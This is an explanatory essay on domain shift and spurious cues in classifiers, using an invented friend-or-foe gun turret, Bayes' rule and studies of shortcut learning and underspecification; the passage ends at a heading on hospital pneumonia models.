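# Using a classifier outside the setting it was trained for: domain shift and the friend-or-foe turret

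## The friend-or-foe turret and the kinds of domain shift

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as an image, one of a fixed set of labels: spam or ordinary mail, tumour or healthy tissue, friend or foe. Engineers usually train it on examples that people have labelled, rather than writing its rules by hand. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs match those labels as often as possible. Engineers then test the model on labelled examples held back from training. The share it labels correctly is its accuracy, and this is usually the figure that accompanies the model when somebody buys it or installs it elsewhere.

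The figure from a test on held-back examples predicts later performance, assuming the later cases come from the same distribution. This means that each kind of case turns up as often as it did among the examples and has the same labels. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the "closed-world assumption" and note that developers often make it for training, testing and operation.

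The training setting is the places, people, equipment and period that the training examples came from. The deployment setting is where and when people use the model. Domain shift is any difference between the data from the two settings. Many such differences are harmless, but others make the classifier unfit for its purpose while its scores stay as high as before. In some of these cases, its accuracy does not change either.

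### One turret, two places

Take an invented case. An army sets up an automated gun turret with a camera at a frontier outpost. Its engineers train a classifier on recordings of people who approached the outpost, each of whom soldiers later identified as hostile or harmless. Half of the recorded people were hostile. A visible rifle marks 95% of the hostile people and 5% of the harmless ones, and no other cue in the recordings does better, so training settles on the rule "rifle means foe". (A real image classifier would combine thousands of weaker cues. A single one keeps the arithmetic in view.)

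Of 10,000 people who come to the outpost, 5,000 are hostile, and the classifier flags 4,750 of them. It also flags 250 of the 5,000 harmless people. It therefore labels 9,500 people correctly, an accuracy of 95%. Precision, the share of flagged people who are hostile, is 4,750 out of 5,000, also 95%.

Now the army moves the turret to a valley where 1% of the people are hostile, and nothing else changes. Of 10,000 people, 100 are hostile, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless people, which is 495. Accuracy is still 95%, because the error rate is 5% in both groups and therefore in any mixture of them. Labelling everybody harmless would give 99% accuracy. Precision has dropped to 95 out of 590, or about 16%, so roughly five of every six people the turret marks as enemies are harmless. An officer who watched only the accuracy would not notice this drop.

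Suppose also that 30% of the harmless people in the valley carry rifles to guard their livestock. The classifier now flags 2,970 of them along with the 95 enemies. Precision is 95 out of 3,065, about 3%, and accuracy falls to 70%. The rifle is a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the training setting but may not elsewhere.

| Per 10,000 people | Outpost | Valley | Valley with armed herders |
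|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile people | 5,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Hostile people flagged | 4,750 | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless people flagged | 250 | 495 | 2,970 |
| False positive rate (share of harmless people flagged) | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| Precision | 95% | 16% | 3% |

### Correcting for the base rate

Bayes' rule gives the same results without the head-count, and separates the two things that went wrong. The probability that a person with a rifle is a foe is P(rifle | foe) × P(foe) / P(rifle), where the bar means "given". The probability that such a person is harmless has the same form and the same denominator. Divide the first by the second and P(rifle) cancels:

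$$\frac{P(\text{foe}\mid\text{rifle})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{rifle})}=\frac{P(\text{foe})}{P(\text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(\text{rifle}\mid\text{foe})}{P(\text{rifle}\mid\text{harmless})}$$

The odds that someone is a foe after the rifle is seen equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often foes carry rifles than harmless people do. At the outpost the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the odds become 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. In the valley the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the same ratio gives odds of 19 to 99, or 16%. With the armed herders the ratio falls to 0.95/0.30, a little over 3, and the odds fall to about 1 to 31, or 3%.

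An engineer can correct the first of these failures without retraining the classifier. The classifier from the outpost gives anyone with a rifle a score of 95%. An engineer who knows that 1% of the valley's people are hostile can convert that score to odds (19 to 1), divide by the prior odds in the training setting (1 to 1) and multiply by the prior odds in the valley (1 to 99). Converting the result back to a probability gives 16%, the true figure.

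She may not need to know the 1% in advance. If a share π of the valley's people is hostile, the classifier should flag 0.95π + 0.05(1 − π) of everyone who passes. It flags 5.9%, so π is 1%. She could also use an expectation-maximisation algorithm by Saerens and colleagues, which *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) extends to more general kinds of label. The algorithm starts from the training rate, corrects every score for that rate, averages the corrected scores to get a new estimate, and repeats. For the turret, the estimate goes from 50% to about 10%, then 5%, then 3%, and settles at 1%.

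The correction makes the score accurate but doesn't make the classifier any better at telling the two groups apart, since a rifle is still only 19 times as common among foes as among friends. If the turret flags only people whose corrected probability exceeds one half, it will flag nobody in the valley, so it will be right 99% of the time and miss every enemy. A cue would need a likelihood ratio above 99 to raise the probability past one half there, and a ratio of 1,881 to reach the outpost's 95%. Whether a score of 16% is useful depends on what it is used for. A patrol might well go to look at 590 people to find 95 enemies, but nobody could defend shooting all 590.

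The correction also fails when the herders are present. It assumes that the likelihood ratio is still 19, so even an engineer who knew the right base rate would calculate a 16% chance that a person with a rifle is hostile, when the true figure is 3%. Using the estimated base rate gives a worse result. With the herders present, the turret flags 30.65% of all passers-by. Putting that figure into the same equation gives a π of 28.5%, as though more than a quarter of the people in the valley were hostile, and raises the corrected score for a person with a rifle to 88%. The estimate is too high because the calculation attributes the herders' rifles to an increase in enemies. An engineer can't detect this error from the unlabelled pictures, because armed herders add to the count of rifles just as enemies would.

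### Covariate, label and concept shift

The two valleys differ from the outpost in different ways, and statisticians have names for the main kinds of difference. In what follows, x is the input, y is the label, and P and Q are probabilities in the training and deployment settings. Any joint distribution of inputs and labels can be split into how common each input is and how likely each label is given that input, or into how common each label is and how likely each input is given that label. Each kind of shift changes one part of a split and keeps the other fixed.

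Label shift is the move from the outpost to the valley without herders. Fewer enemies come, but enemies look as they did before, and so do harmless people:

$$Q(y)\neq P(y),\qquad Q(x\mid y)=P(x\mid y)$$

*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) lists "prior probability shift" and "class-prior change" as other names for label shift. The base-rate correction is exact under label shift, but this is a strong condition. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) relaxes it by letting label frequencies change differently for different values of a known feature, which for the turret could be the hour. Suppose one valley passer-by in eleven comes at night, and 10% of night-time travellers are hostile but only 0.1% of daytime ones are. The overall rate is still 1%, so a single correction puts the chance that someone with a rifle is hostile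 at 16%, when it is actually 68% by night and 2% by day.

In covariate shift ("covariates" being the statistician's word for inputs) the mix of inputs changes, while a given input still calls for the same label with the same probability:

$$Q(x)\neq P(x),\qquad Q(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x)$$

The turret might be moved from the outpost to a valley where people wear long coats and arrive at dusk. A coat with a rifle under it means the same thing in the valley as it did at the outpost, but the outpost's recordings contained few examples. Hodge and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a vision model learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. They also include causes in the equipment itself, such as a blurred camera or a mounting that has begun to vibrate.

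This can do damage even if every input keeps its meaning. One reason is that the classifier errs more on some inputs than on others, and its accuracy is an average over whatever mix it receives. If it mislabelled 2% of the people seen in full light at the outpost and 20% of those seen at dusk, and one person in six came at dusk, its overall error rate there would be the familiar 5%. If half the valley's people come at dusk, the error rate is 11%, though the classifier treats each picture just as it did before. An engineer could work out that 11% beforehand from the outpost's own records. If nobody had come to the outpost at dusk, the records would hold no error rate for dusk, and the classifier would still give everyone who appeared then a label and a score.

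Concept shift is the case in which the same input now calls for a different label, or for the same label with a different probability. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines it in a strict form, with the inputs themselves unchanged:

$$Q(x)=P(x),\qquad Q(y\mid x)\neq P(y\mid x)$$

In the newspaper example given there, the same stream of articles reaches two cities, and which articles count as local news depends on the city. At the outpost, the equivalent is a militia that changes sides. Its men are enemies on Monday and allies on Tuesday, but they carry the same rifles, wear the same green armbands and walk the same paths, so nothing the camera records has changed. More recordings from before the change would only reinforce the old label, and a monitor that looked for unusual pictures would not detect the change. The label changed because of an agreement between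 commanders, so the turret can get the new one only from someone who has heard of the agreement.

These definitions are harder to apply than to state. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* calls the difference between covariate and label shift subtle, and the turret example shows why. When enemies become rare, rifles do too, so the mix of inputs changes, as it does in covariate shift. The probability that an armed person is hostile also falls from 95% to 16%, which looks like concept shift. The change is label shift because the appearance of each group stays the same, but counting rifles can't confirm that.

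The valley with the herders fits none of the definitions, because both the share of enemies and the look of harmless people have changed. The kind of shift also depends on what the classifier receives. If the input is only "rifle or no rifle", the meaning of that input has changed. If the input is the whole picture, including the sheep, its meaning may be unchanged, since an armed man among sheep was probably a herder at the outpost too. In that case the problem is that the outpost's recordings had hardly any sheep, which better training data could in principle fix.

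Researchers have long known that real cases mix the types. According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, covariate shift and label shift are the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with, but critics have found either one alone insufficient for common tasks. The paper works with a combined form, which can arise from a label shift followed by a covariate shift or the reverse. Anyone moving a classifier needs to know which kind of shift to expect before choosing a correction, and finding out takes knowledge of the new setting, usually including some labelled cases from it.

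### Bad data or the wrong place

Such failures can also be sorted by their cause. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard, so a system can deviate from a statistical standard while meeting a moral one, or the other way round. They trace bias to five sources: the training data, the choice of which information the algorithm may use, the processing (for instance, a deliberately skewed estimator), use outside the intended context, and misreading of the output.

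The first and fourth of these matter most for domain shift. Training data bias arises when developers train a model on data that misrepresent its intended context. The paper's example is a self-driving car meant for the whole United States but trained only on the streets of Pittsburgh, where it may learn local driving customs as if they were general. Transfer context bias arises when someone uses a model outside its intended context. The same American car will fail in Britain, where people drive on the left, even if its American data were flawless. A less obvious case is a healthcare system moved from a research hospital to a rural clinic, where the patients differ and the resources it relies on may be missing.

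Danks and London admit that the line is a fine one. If the car's makers had intended it for worldwide driving, its failure in Britain would count as a fault in the training data. The same distinction applies to the turret. If its makers designed it for the whole frontier and recorded people at one outpost because that was convenient, they are responsible for the 495 harmless people it flags in the valley. If they built it for the outpost and told the army so, the officer who had it moved is responsible. The recordings, the rule and the 495 people are the same in both cases, so the taxonomy is little help in working out what the error is or how to fix it. That requires the three kinds of shift. The taxonomy helps settle who should have prevented the error, but only where somebody stated the intended context, and Danks and London concede that it often goes unstated.

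In 2018 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research adopted the scheme in a primer on weapons, *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, to which Danks contributed. The primer's example of transfer is an autonomous weapon that works well on open terrain and is then used in a densely populated city. The primer holds that commanders should know a weapon's intended contexts and how it performs in them, and should use it only there, but it also notes that armies have long used weapons for purposes their designers never had in mind.

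UNIDIR is more pessimistic about training data than the civilian examples would suggest. Weapon developers work far from the battlefield and may be unable to obtain representative data. Even a difference in soil composition can degrade a system's perception. Developers can adjust statistically for a mismatch when they know its type and degree, as with the base rate above, but according to the primer they rarely know its full extent. If they have too few training samples, they may have to assume base rates outright. The rate at an outpost where half the visitors are enemies would be a poor basis for that assumption.

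Misreading, the fifth source, can also occur with the turret. An officer who hears that it is "95% accurate" may think that 95% of the people it flags are enemies. At the outpost he would have been right, but only because the two figures happened to be equal. In the valley his figure is six times too high.

### The conditions under which a figure holds

If both blame and remedy depend on context, the context has to be reported with the performance figure. A model's validity domain is the set of conditions of use under which it has been shown to perform as stated. Engineers use a related term, "operational design domain", for a written list of the conditions in which a system is designed to work. Hodge and colleagues describe safety claims as conditional on that domain, so nobody can assume that the guarantees still hold once a system leaves it.

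The design domain can be wider than the validity domain. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the car may never have learned the sign if only a handful of training images show it. Hodge and colleagues identify this region, inside the design domain but beyond the model's competence, as important for safety. The turret would have such a region if its specification included night operation but all its recordings came from the daytime.

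A validity domain is also specific to a claim. The claim "This classifier is 95% accurate" holds at the outpost, in the valley without herders, and anywhere else that 95% of foes and 5% of harmless people carry rifles. The claim "95% of the people it flags are hostile" holds only where those rates apply and half of the people who come are hostile. The turret therefore has a broad domain for the first claim and a very narrow one for the second, which is the one a person in front of the gun has reason to care about.

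### A real sentry gun and its one place

No army is known to field a turret that sorts friend from foe as the invented one does. The nearest thing in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is software that the South Korean firm DODAAM was reportedly developing for its Super aEgis II gun. It would identify a target as friend or foe from features of the uniform, so any change of clothing could cause errors. The survey found three models of robotic sentry gun, which recognised targets chiefly by heat and motion and could not tell civilians from soldiers.

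Samsung Techwin built one of the three, the SGR-A1, for the demilitarized zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas. According to *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), the engineers programmed the gun to identify any human in the zone as an enemy. Velez-Green defends this choice by arguing that the zone is so heavily fortified that no civilians are in it, and that most North Korean refugees go around it through China, Laos and Thailand, so anyone who gets within range can reasonably be presumed to be a combatant. He writes that such a weapon would do more harm than good at the border between the United States and Mexico, because the vast majority of people who cross there are not military threats.

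Flagging everyone is an extreme design in terms of Bayes' rule. Its likelihood ratio is 1, since it flags foes and harmless people equally often, so its precision equals the local share of foes. It would always be right where only enemies can enter, but in the turret's valley it would be right about one person in a hundred. Lawyers have disagreed about fully autonomous sentry guns on similar grounds. SIPRI reports that some consider their use necessarily unlawful because the guns cannot distinguish civilians from military targets, while others would accept it in an area, such as the DMZ, where one can reasonably assume that no civilians are present and where the circumstances make force proportionate.

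Sources disagree about how far the SGR-A1 could act on its presumption. Velez-Green trusts reports that it could select and engage targets by itself while an operator stood by to stop it. He cites a study for the US Office of Naval Research, several news outlets, and a remark by the leader of the Samsung team that a human "should" make the ultimate decision to shoot, which Velez-Green takes to imply that the robot could make it. Samsung denied this, and a company spokesman said in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically. SIPRI describes a gun that only alerted an operator, who then took control. Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against autonomous weapons and had no motive to understate this one's autonomy, also wrote that it fires if a human grants the command. The evidence for autonomy is mostly secondary reports and one ambiguous sentence. But as Velez-Green points out,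 neither the company nor the government could easily have admitted to the capability, so the denials are weak evidence against it. A false presumption would cause a needless alert if a person decided whether to fire, but could kill someone if the robot fired on its own.

Accounts differ even on where the guns stood. Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010) cites a Yonhap news agency report that the army was testing armed robots at a guard post on the southern side of the zone, and Velez-Green mentions reports of several units in operation. SIPRI maintains that the army never fielded them in the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there, and lists the model as already retired. It adds that the army deployed the SGR-A1 experimentally in Iraq and Afghanistan. Both countries are full of civilians, so a presumption that every human is an enemy would have been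 false there nearly all the time.

The presumption has exceptions inside the zone too. On 21 September 2026, a North Korean land mine injured three South Korean soldiers during an operation in the DMZ, and the army's chief of staff has since proposed sending robots and drones on such missions instead (Bahk, 2026, *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson*). A gun that treated every human in the zone as an enemy would have treated those soldiers as enemies too.

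## Why training data cannot show a classifier which cues are local

According to Velez-Green, the SGR-A1's engineers decided that every human in the zone counts as an enemy, so they could also have written down where that presumption holds. The hypothetical turret learned the rule "rifle means foe" from the outpost's recordings without anyone choosing it, and nothing in those recordings marks the rifle as a cue that works only there.

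### Two rules with one score

Training searches for the rule with the lowest average error on the examples. For a rule f, with xᵢ the i-th of n recordings and yᵢ its label, that average is

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where ℓ is the penalty for an answer, in the simplest case 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The rule enters the formula only through its answers on the n recordings. Two rules that give the same answers there have the same average error, however far apart they are on everything else.

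Suppose the outpost's camera also records how people move, and the people with rifles are exactly those who move from cover to cover. The rules "rifle means foe" and "moving from cover to cover means foe" then flag the same 5,000 people, make the same 500 mistakes and have the same 95% accuracy. The table shows a smaller example of such a tie, and what happens to it in the valley and in a town under shellfire.

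| Place | Person | Rifle | Moves from cover to cover | Truth | Rifle rule | Conduct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpost | Scout | Yes | Yes | Hostile | Right | Right |
| Outpost | Raider | Yes | Yes | Hostile | Right | Right |
| Outpost | Hunter stalking a deer | Yes | Yes | Harmless | Wrong | Wrong |
| Outpost | Trader | No | No | Harmless | Right | Right |
| Outpost | Postman | No | No | Harmless | Right | Right |
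| Valley | Herder | Yes | No | Harmless | Wrong | Right |
| Valley | Bomber with a satchel | No | Yes | Hostile | Wrong | Right |
| Valley | Pedlar | No | No | Harmless | Right | Right |
| Shelled town | Woman buying bread | No | Yes | Harmless | Right | Wrong |
| Shelled town | Enemy rifleman | Yes | Yes | Hostile | Right | Right |

Each rule gets four of the five people at the outpost right. In the valley, the conduct rule gets all three people right and the rifle rule only one. But in the shelled town, everybody runs from doorway to doorway, and the conduct rule flags a woman out buying bread, so its success in the valley doesn't show that conduct marks an enemy everywhere. Either cue can mislead in some settings, and nobody could tell from the outpost's recordings which settings those are.

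Two yes-or-no cues make four combinations, but the outpost data contain only two of them, both cues or neither. There are four possible rules for labeling the other two combinations: go by the rifle, go by conduct, flag anyone with either cue, or flag only people with both. All four rules score the same on data from the outpost. Holding back some of the recordings for a test or recording another million people there wouldn't help, because the two cues would still coincide. With five cues that always occur together, there would be 32 combinations, 30 of them unseen, and 2³⁰ rules (more than a billion) would score the same.

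Real cues seldom coincide so exactly, so the examples usually do favour one rule, but it may be the wrong one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained two classifiers to tell posts in a Christian newsgroup from posts in an atheist one. The first used the full posts, including headers and authors' names. The second used a version with many such features removed by hand. On held-back posts, the first scored 94.0% and the second 88.6%. On web pages about the same two subjects, the first fell to 57.3% and the second to 69.0%, so anyone who chose by the held-back score would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

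In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this kind of case a structural failure, meaning that a rule that would work in a new setting cannot also get the best score in the training setting. They use "underspecification" for cases where such a rule would score as well as any other in the training setting, but the training procedure may still return a different one.

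### What settles a tie

Training still returns one rule, and which one depends on the learner's inductive bias, the assumptions it uses to generalise from its examples to other cases. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trace this bias to the network's architecture, the training data, the penalty and the procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers. They use the name "shortcut learning" to group many known failures in which a rule does well on standard tests but fails in harder conditions. The phenomenon is older than the name and extends beyond machines. They retell a story about rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint.

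Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the problem with small pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. At least three rules fit: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel, learned to classify by position and fell to random guessing once position no longer matched the label. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a network could not infer the difference between the intended rule and the shortcut from those pictures. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have taken this shortcut, so an engineer could have ruled it out before training by choosing that architecture.

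Later work has looked more closely at which cue a model comes to rely on. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) distinguishes between a cue's predictivity and its availability, terms it takes from *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023). It defines predictivity as the share of examples in which the cue matches the label, and availability as how easily a model can extract the cue and use it. At the outpost, rifle and conduct both have a predictivity of 95%. But a rifle is a dark straight line in a single frame, while conduct takes many frames to see, so the rifle is much more available. Researchers have no agreed measure of availability. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) proposes that networks first learn whatever varies most across the raw data, often background or colour. In its test on coloured digits, colour alone accounted for about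 a quarter of the total variance.

A network can rely so heavily on the more available cue that it ignores an equally good one. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues joined handwritten digits to photographs, so that a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label. Every network they trained, whatever its size, used only the digit, and swapping the photograph made no difference. The 2026 paper found networks that do use the photographs, so inability does not explain why the earlier networks ignored them.

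Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, ran a similar test with ten classes. A standard network scored no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. They found that changing only the activation function, the small formula that each unit applies to its input, could steer the network towards either the digit or the photograph. The steering was partial, because with enough training the network came to rely mainly on the digit again. They conclude that the preference for simple cues comes from a match between architecture and data and is not an inevitable effect of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training procedure. For one simplified model, however, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that SGD does favour the shortcut.

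More data can change which cue a classifier learns if the cues do not coincide perfectly. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression. The learner must describe both its rule and the labels, and the labels take fewer bits to describe the better the rule predicts them. It moves from a simple cue to a complex one only when the bits saved on the labels exceed the extra bits needed to describe the rule. Suppose the conduct rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the rifle rule, but saves a hundredth of a bit per recording because a few herders do pass the outpost. The saving matches the extra bits after 100,000 recordings. If the cues coincide exactly, the conduct rule saves nothing on the labels, so no number of recordings is enough. The theory also predicts that extra data can sometimes do harm, by leading the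 learner to adopt a complex cue that is itself unreliable. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched cues in the order the theory predicts.

### Fifty networks that differ only by chance

Classifiers with the same architecture and training data can differ widely in accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. On photographs held back from training, the 50 networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's rank on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its rank on the pixelated ones. Copies of a larger model pre-trained on 300 million images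 also differed more on altered images, with a spread of 0.1 points on the ordinary test and 1.9 points on pictures with altered contrast.

They found the same thing when the equipment changed. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed more from each other on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave about equally trustworthy scores on each of the four camera types in the training data, but on the fifth type, one copy's scores were more trustworthy than the other's.

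The spread is good evidence that many different rules score equally well on the ordinary test, and that chance determines which one a network learns. But it accounts for little of the failure. Pixelation lowered the average network's score by 56 points, and the lucky networks did only a few points better than the unlucky ones. Whatever made these networks fragile was mostly common to all 50, which suggests that the cause lies in the architecture and the data.

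The paper's clearest example of underspecification is a standard model of an epidemic. The number of infected people at first grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how fast an infected person infects others and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. An illness with β = 1.2 and D = 1 and one with β = 0.3 and D = 10 both grow at 0.2 a day, so they fit the early case counts equally well. Yet at the peak, the first has about 1.5% of the population infected at once and the second about 30%. Modellers choose between them using facts from outside the case counts, such as how long patients carry the virus.

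An engineer training a classifier makes many choices, usually for convenience, that work like the starting guess for D. One is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) finds that large learning rates make networks less reliant on spurious cues. In the tasks it studies, the true cue predicts the label perfectly and the spurious one does not, yet a network can still rely on the spurious one.

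### The same answer everywhere

Suppose the turret has the best rule its camera allows. The rule still gives the same picture the same score wherever the turret stands. A person with a rifle has a 95% probability of being hostile at the outpost and a 3% probability in the valley with the armed herders. If nothing else in the picture shows where it was taken, no single score is right in both places. Training on equal numbers of people from the two places would produce a score of 60%, which is wrong in both.

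A newly posted sentry can be told which cues are local. If someone tells him on his first morning that the herders carry rifles, he gives a rifle less weight as a sign of a foe, without seeing any labelled examples. Engineers can give a classifier its location as an extra input, but recordings from a single outpost all have the same location, so training on them cannot teach the classifier what a different location means.

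People can also set a cue aside without being told to. In *War and Technology*, the military ethicist Shannon French recounts that a US colonel in Somalia in 1992 had orders to destroy three enemy tanks, and their turrets began to swing towards his troops. His subordinates shouted for permission to fire, but he refused. Then the hatches opened, and children who had been playing in the abandoned tanks climbed out. French can only guess at what made the colonel hesitate, perhaps something slightly wrong in the way the turrets moved. The case shows that a person may override the most obvious cue in front of him, though not that soldiers usually judge so well. The friend-or-foe turret's rule could override that cue only if training had attached some weight to whatever the colonel noticed.

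### The tank detector

The best-known illustration of this is a story about the US Army. In the usual version, researchers took 100 photographs of tanks hidden among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained a neural network on half of each set, and found that it sorted the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tried its own photographs, and the network did no better than chance. In the researchers' set, all the tank photographs came from cloudy days and all the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Testing on the held-back half had not exposed the fault because those photographs had the same link between tanks and weather.

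The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, collects versions from several decades and finds no primary source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and on whether the network had picked up on clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. In *Detecting Tanks*, Kaufman (2015) traced the story in print to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, which calls it a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story in a book that year, in nearly the same words but without the word "legend".

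The computer scientist Edward Fredkin described a possible origin of the tank story in a 2013 email, which Gwern reproduces. About half a century earlier, Fredkin had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network that could detect tanks. He remarked from the audience that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so the network might merely have learned to tell bright from dim. He doesn't mention that anyone checked. Gwern suggests the talk was about a project that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall described in 1964. That project's preparation of the photographs seems to have removed differences in overall brightness, so its network may not have been able to make the mistake. The Army then classified the final reports, which would explain why nobody rebutted the rumour. Fredkin's fifty-year-old memory is weak evidence, but even if he and Gwern are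 both right, the story began with a question from the audience rather than an observed failure. The legend is now so widespread that the AI Incident Database lists Gwern's debunking, as *Report 422*, under an incident called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks".

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, later recreated the tank story deliberately. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and of forests on dark days, and used them to fine-tune CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on captioned images from the web. The fine-tuned model separated its training pictures perfectly, but not new pictures in which tanks and brightness were less strongly linked. In a random sample of 30 new pictures, most of the 15 it rated most tank-like had no tank. An algorithm from their company, Aligned AI, then found a second rule that fitted the original labels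 and did pick out the tanks in the new pictures. They published sample images without error rates or technical details, so their work is better evidence that the problem exists than that their algorithm solves it.

Gwern thought a modern network was unlikely to rely on brightness, because engineers often vary the brightness of training pictures at random and usually start from a network that already responds to edges and shapes. CLIP already responded to edges and shapes, but in the reconstruction it still used brightness when brightness fitted every label. Gwern also expected ordinary checks to catch the fault, for instance a heat map of the parts of a picture that influence the answer, but the reconstruction doesn't test that.

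### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built another deliberately bad classifier to test whether people would notice. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one course in machine learning, then saw ten of the classifier's answers. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. The students next saw the same ten pictures with the parts that had driven each answer highlighted. This time only three trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the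 snow.

The experimenters deliberately put the rule into the data, though some retellings describe the result as an accident that surprised them. The result is therefore not evidence of how often training goes wrong, but it is evidence of how people judge classifiers. More than a third of a trained audience accepted a snow detector after it got eight out of ten answers right, even though they could see both of the revealing mistakes. It is less certain how much the explanations helped, because no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without them.

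### How far the argument reaches

When several rules fit the training examples equally well, the examples alone do not determine which one a learner returns, but it may still return a good one. Teney and colleagues found that the usual preference for simple functions was close to optimal on several standard image collections. In these tests, however, the networks were given pictures like those in training, so relying on a local cue would have done no harm.

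Gwern thinks the danger is real but overrated, since people routinely apply networks in new contexts with considerable success. If failures were common, teachers would not need a made-up story from the 1960s to illustrate them. A car detector that Torralba and Efros trained on ImageNet in 2011 fell from 57% to 36% when tested on another collection, but it was still useful. Gwern also calls the problem "self-limiting", because the mistakes a system makes in use provide counterexamples that can be used to retrain it.

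Gwern has a point about frequency, since a legend and two classifiers that researchers spoiled on purpose cannot show how often this happens by accident. But Gwern also lists several real accidents. In one, Thomas Dietterich's students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time, and the classifier learned to identify them by the bubbles, which differed from day to day. A map of the influential pixels revealed the problem, as Gwern would predict, but the surprisingly good accuracy figure had not. A partial failure is not obviously better than a total one, because an army would soon withdraw a turret that was always wrong but might spend years using one that had lost a third of its accuracy.

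The claim that the problem limits itself is weaker, because a mistake becomes a counterexample only if somebody discovers it. If the turret shoots a herder and he is logged as an enemy, the next round of training will include him as an example of an armed foe. Asking people to label the cases on which the classifier is least certain doesn't solve this, because they won't be asked about a herder it classifies as an enemy with 95% confidence. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) points out that a model that has learned a spurious cue also bases its certainty on that cue, so it is highly confident about some of the cases it gets wrong.

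Labels for a random sample of passers-by would expose the error, and it need not be a large sample. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains several rules that all fit the original data and then uses labels from the new setting to choose among them. To pick the best of N rules with a probability of at least 1 − δ, when the best has an error rate lower than the next by Δ, it is enough to have

$$m=\frac{2\,(\ln 2N-\ln\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

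labels. In the valley with the herders, the rifle rule is wrong about 30% of the people. If the conduct rule is still wrong about only 5%, the gap is 25 points, and roughly 140 labelled passers-by are enough to choose between the two with 95% confidence. The outpost could record ten million people without supplying one of them.

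## What happened when classifiers were moved

The armed herders are a made-up example, but researchers have measured how real classifiers perform in new settings. Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals, because researchers can check patient records afterwards to see who was ill.

Most medical studies report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The AUC doesn't depend on how common the illness is, so pure label shift leaves it unchanged. If the AUC falls in a new place, something other than the frequency of the illness must differ.

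### Pneumonia at three hospitals

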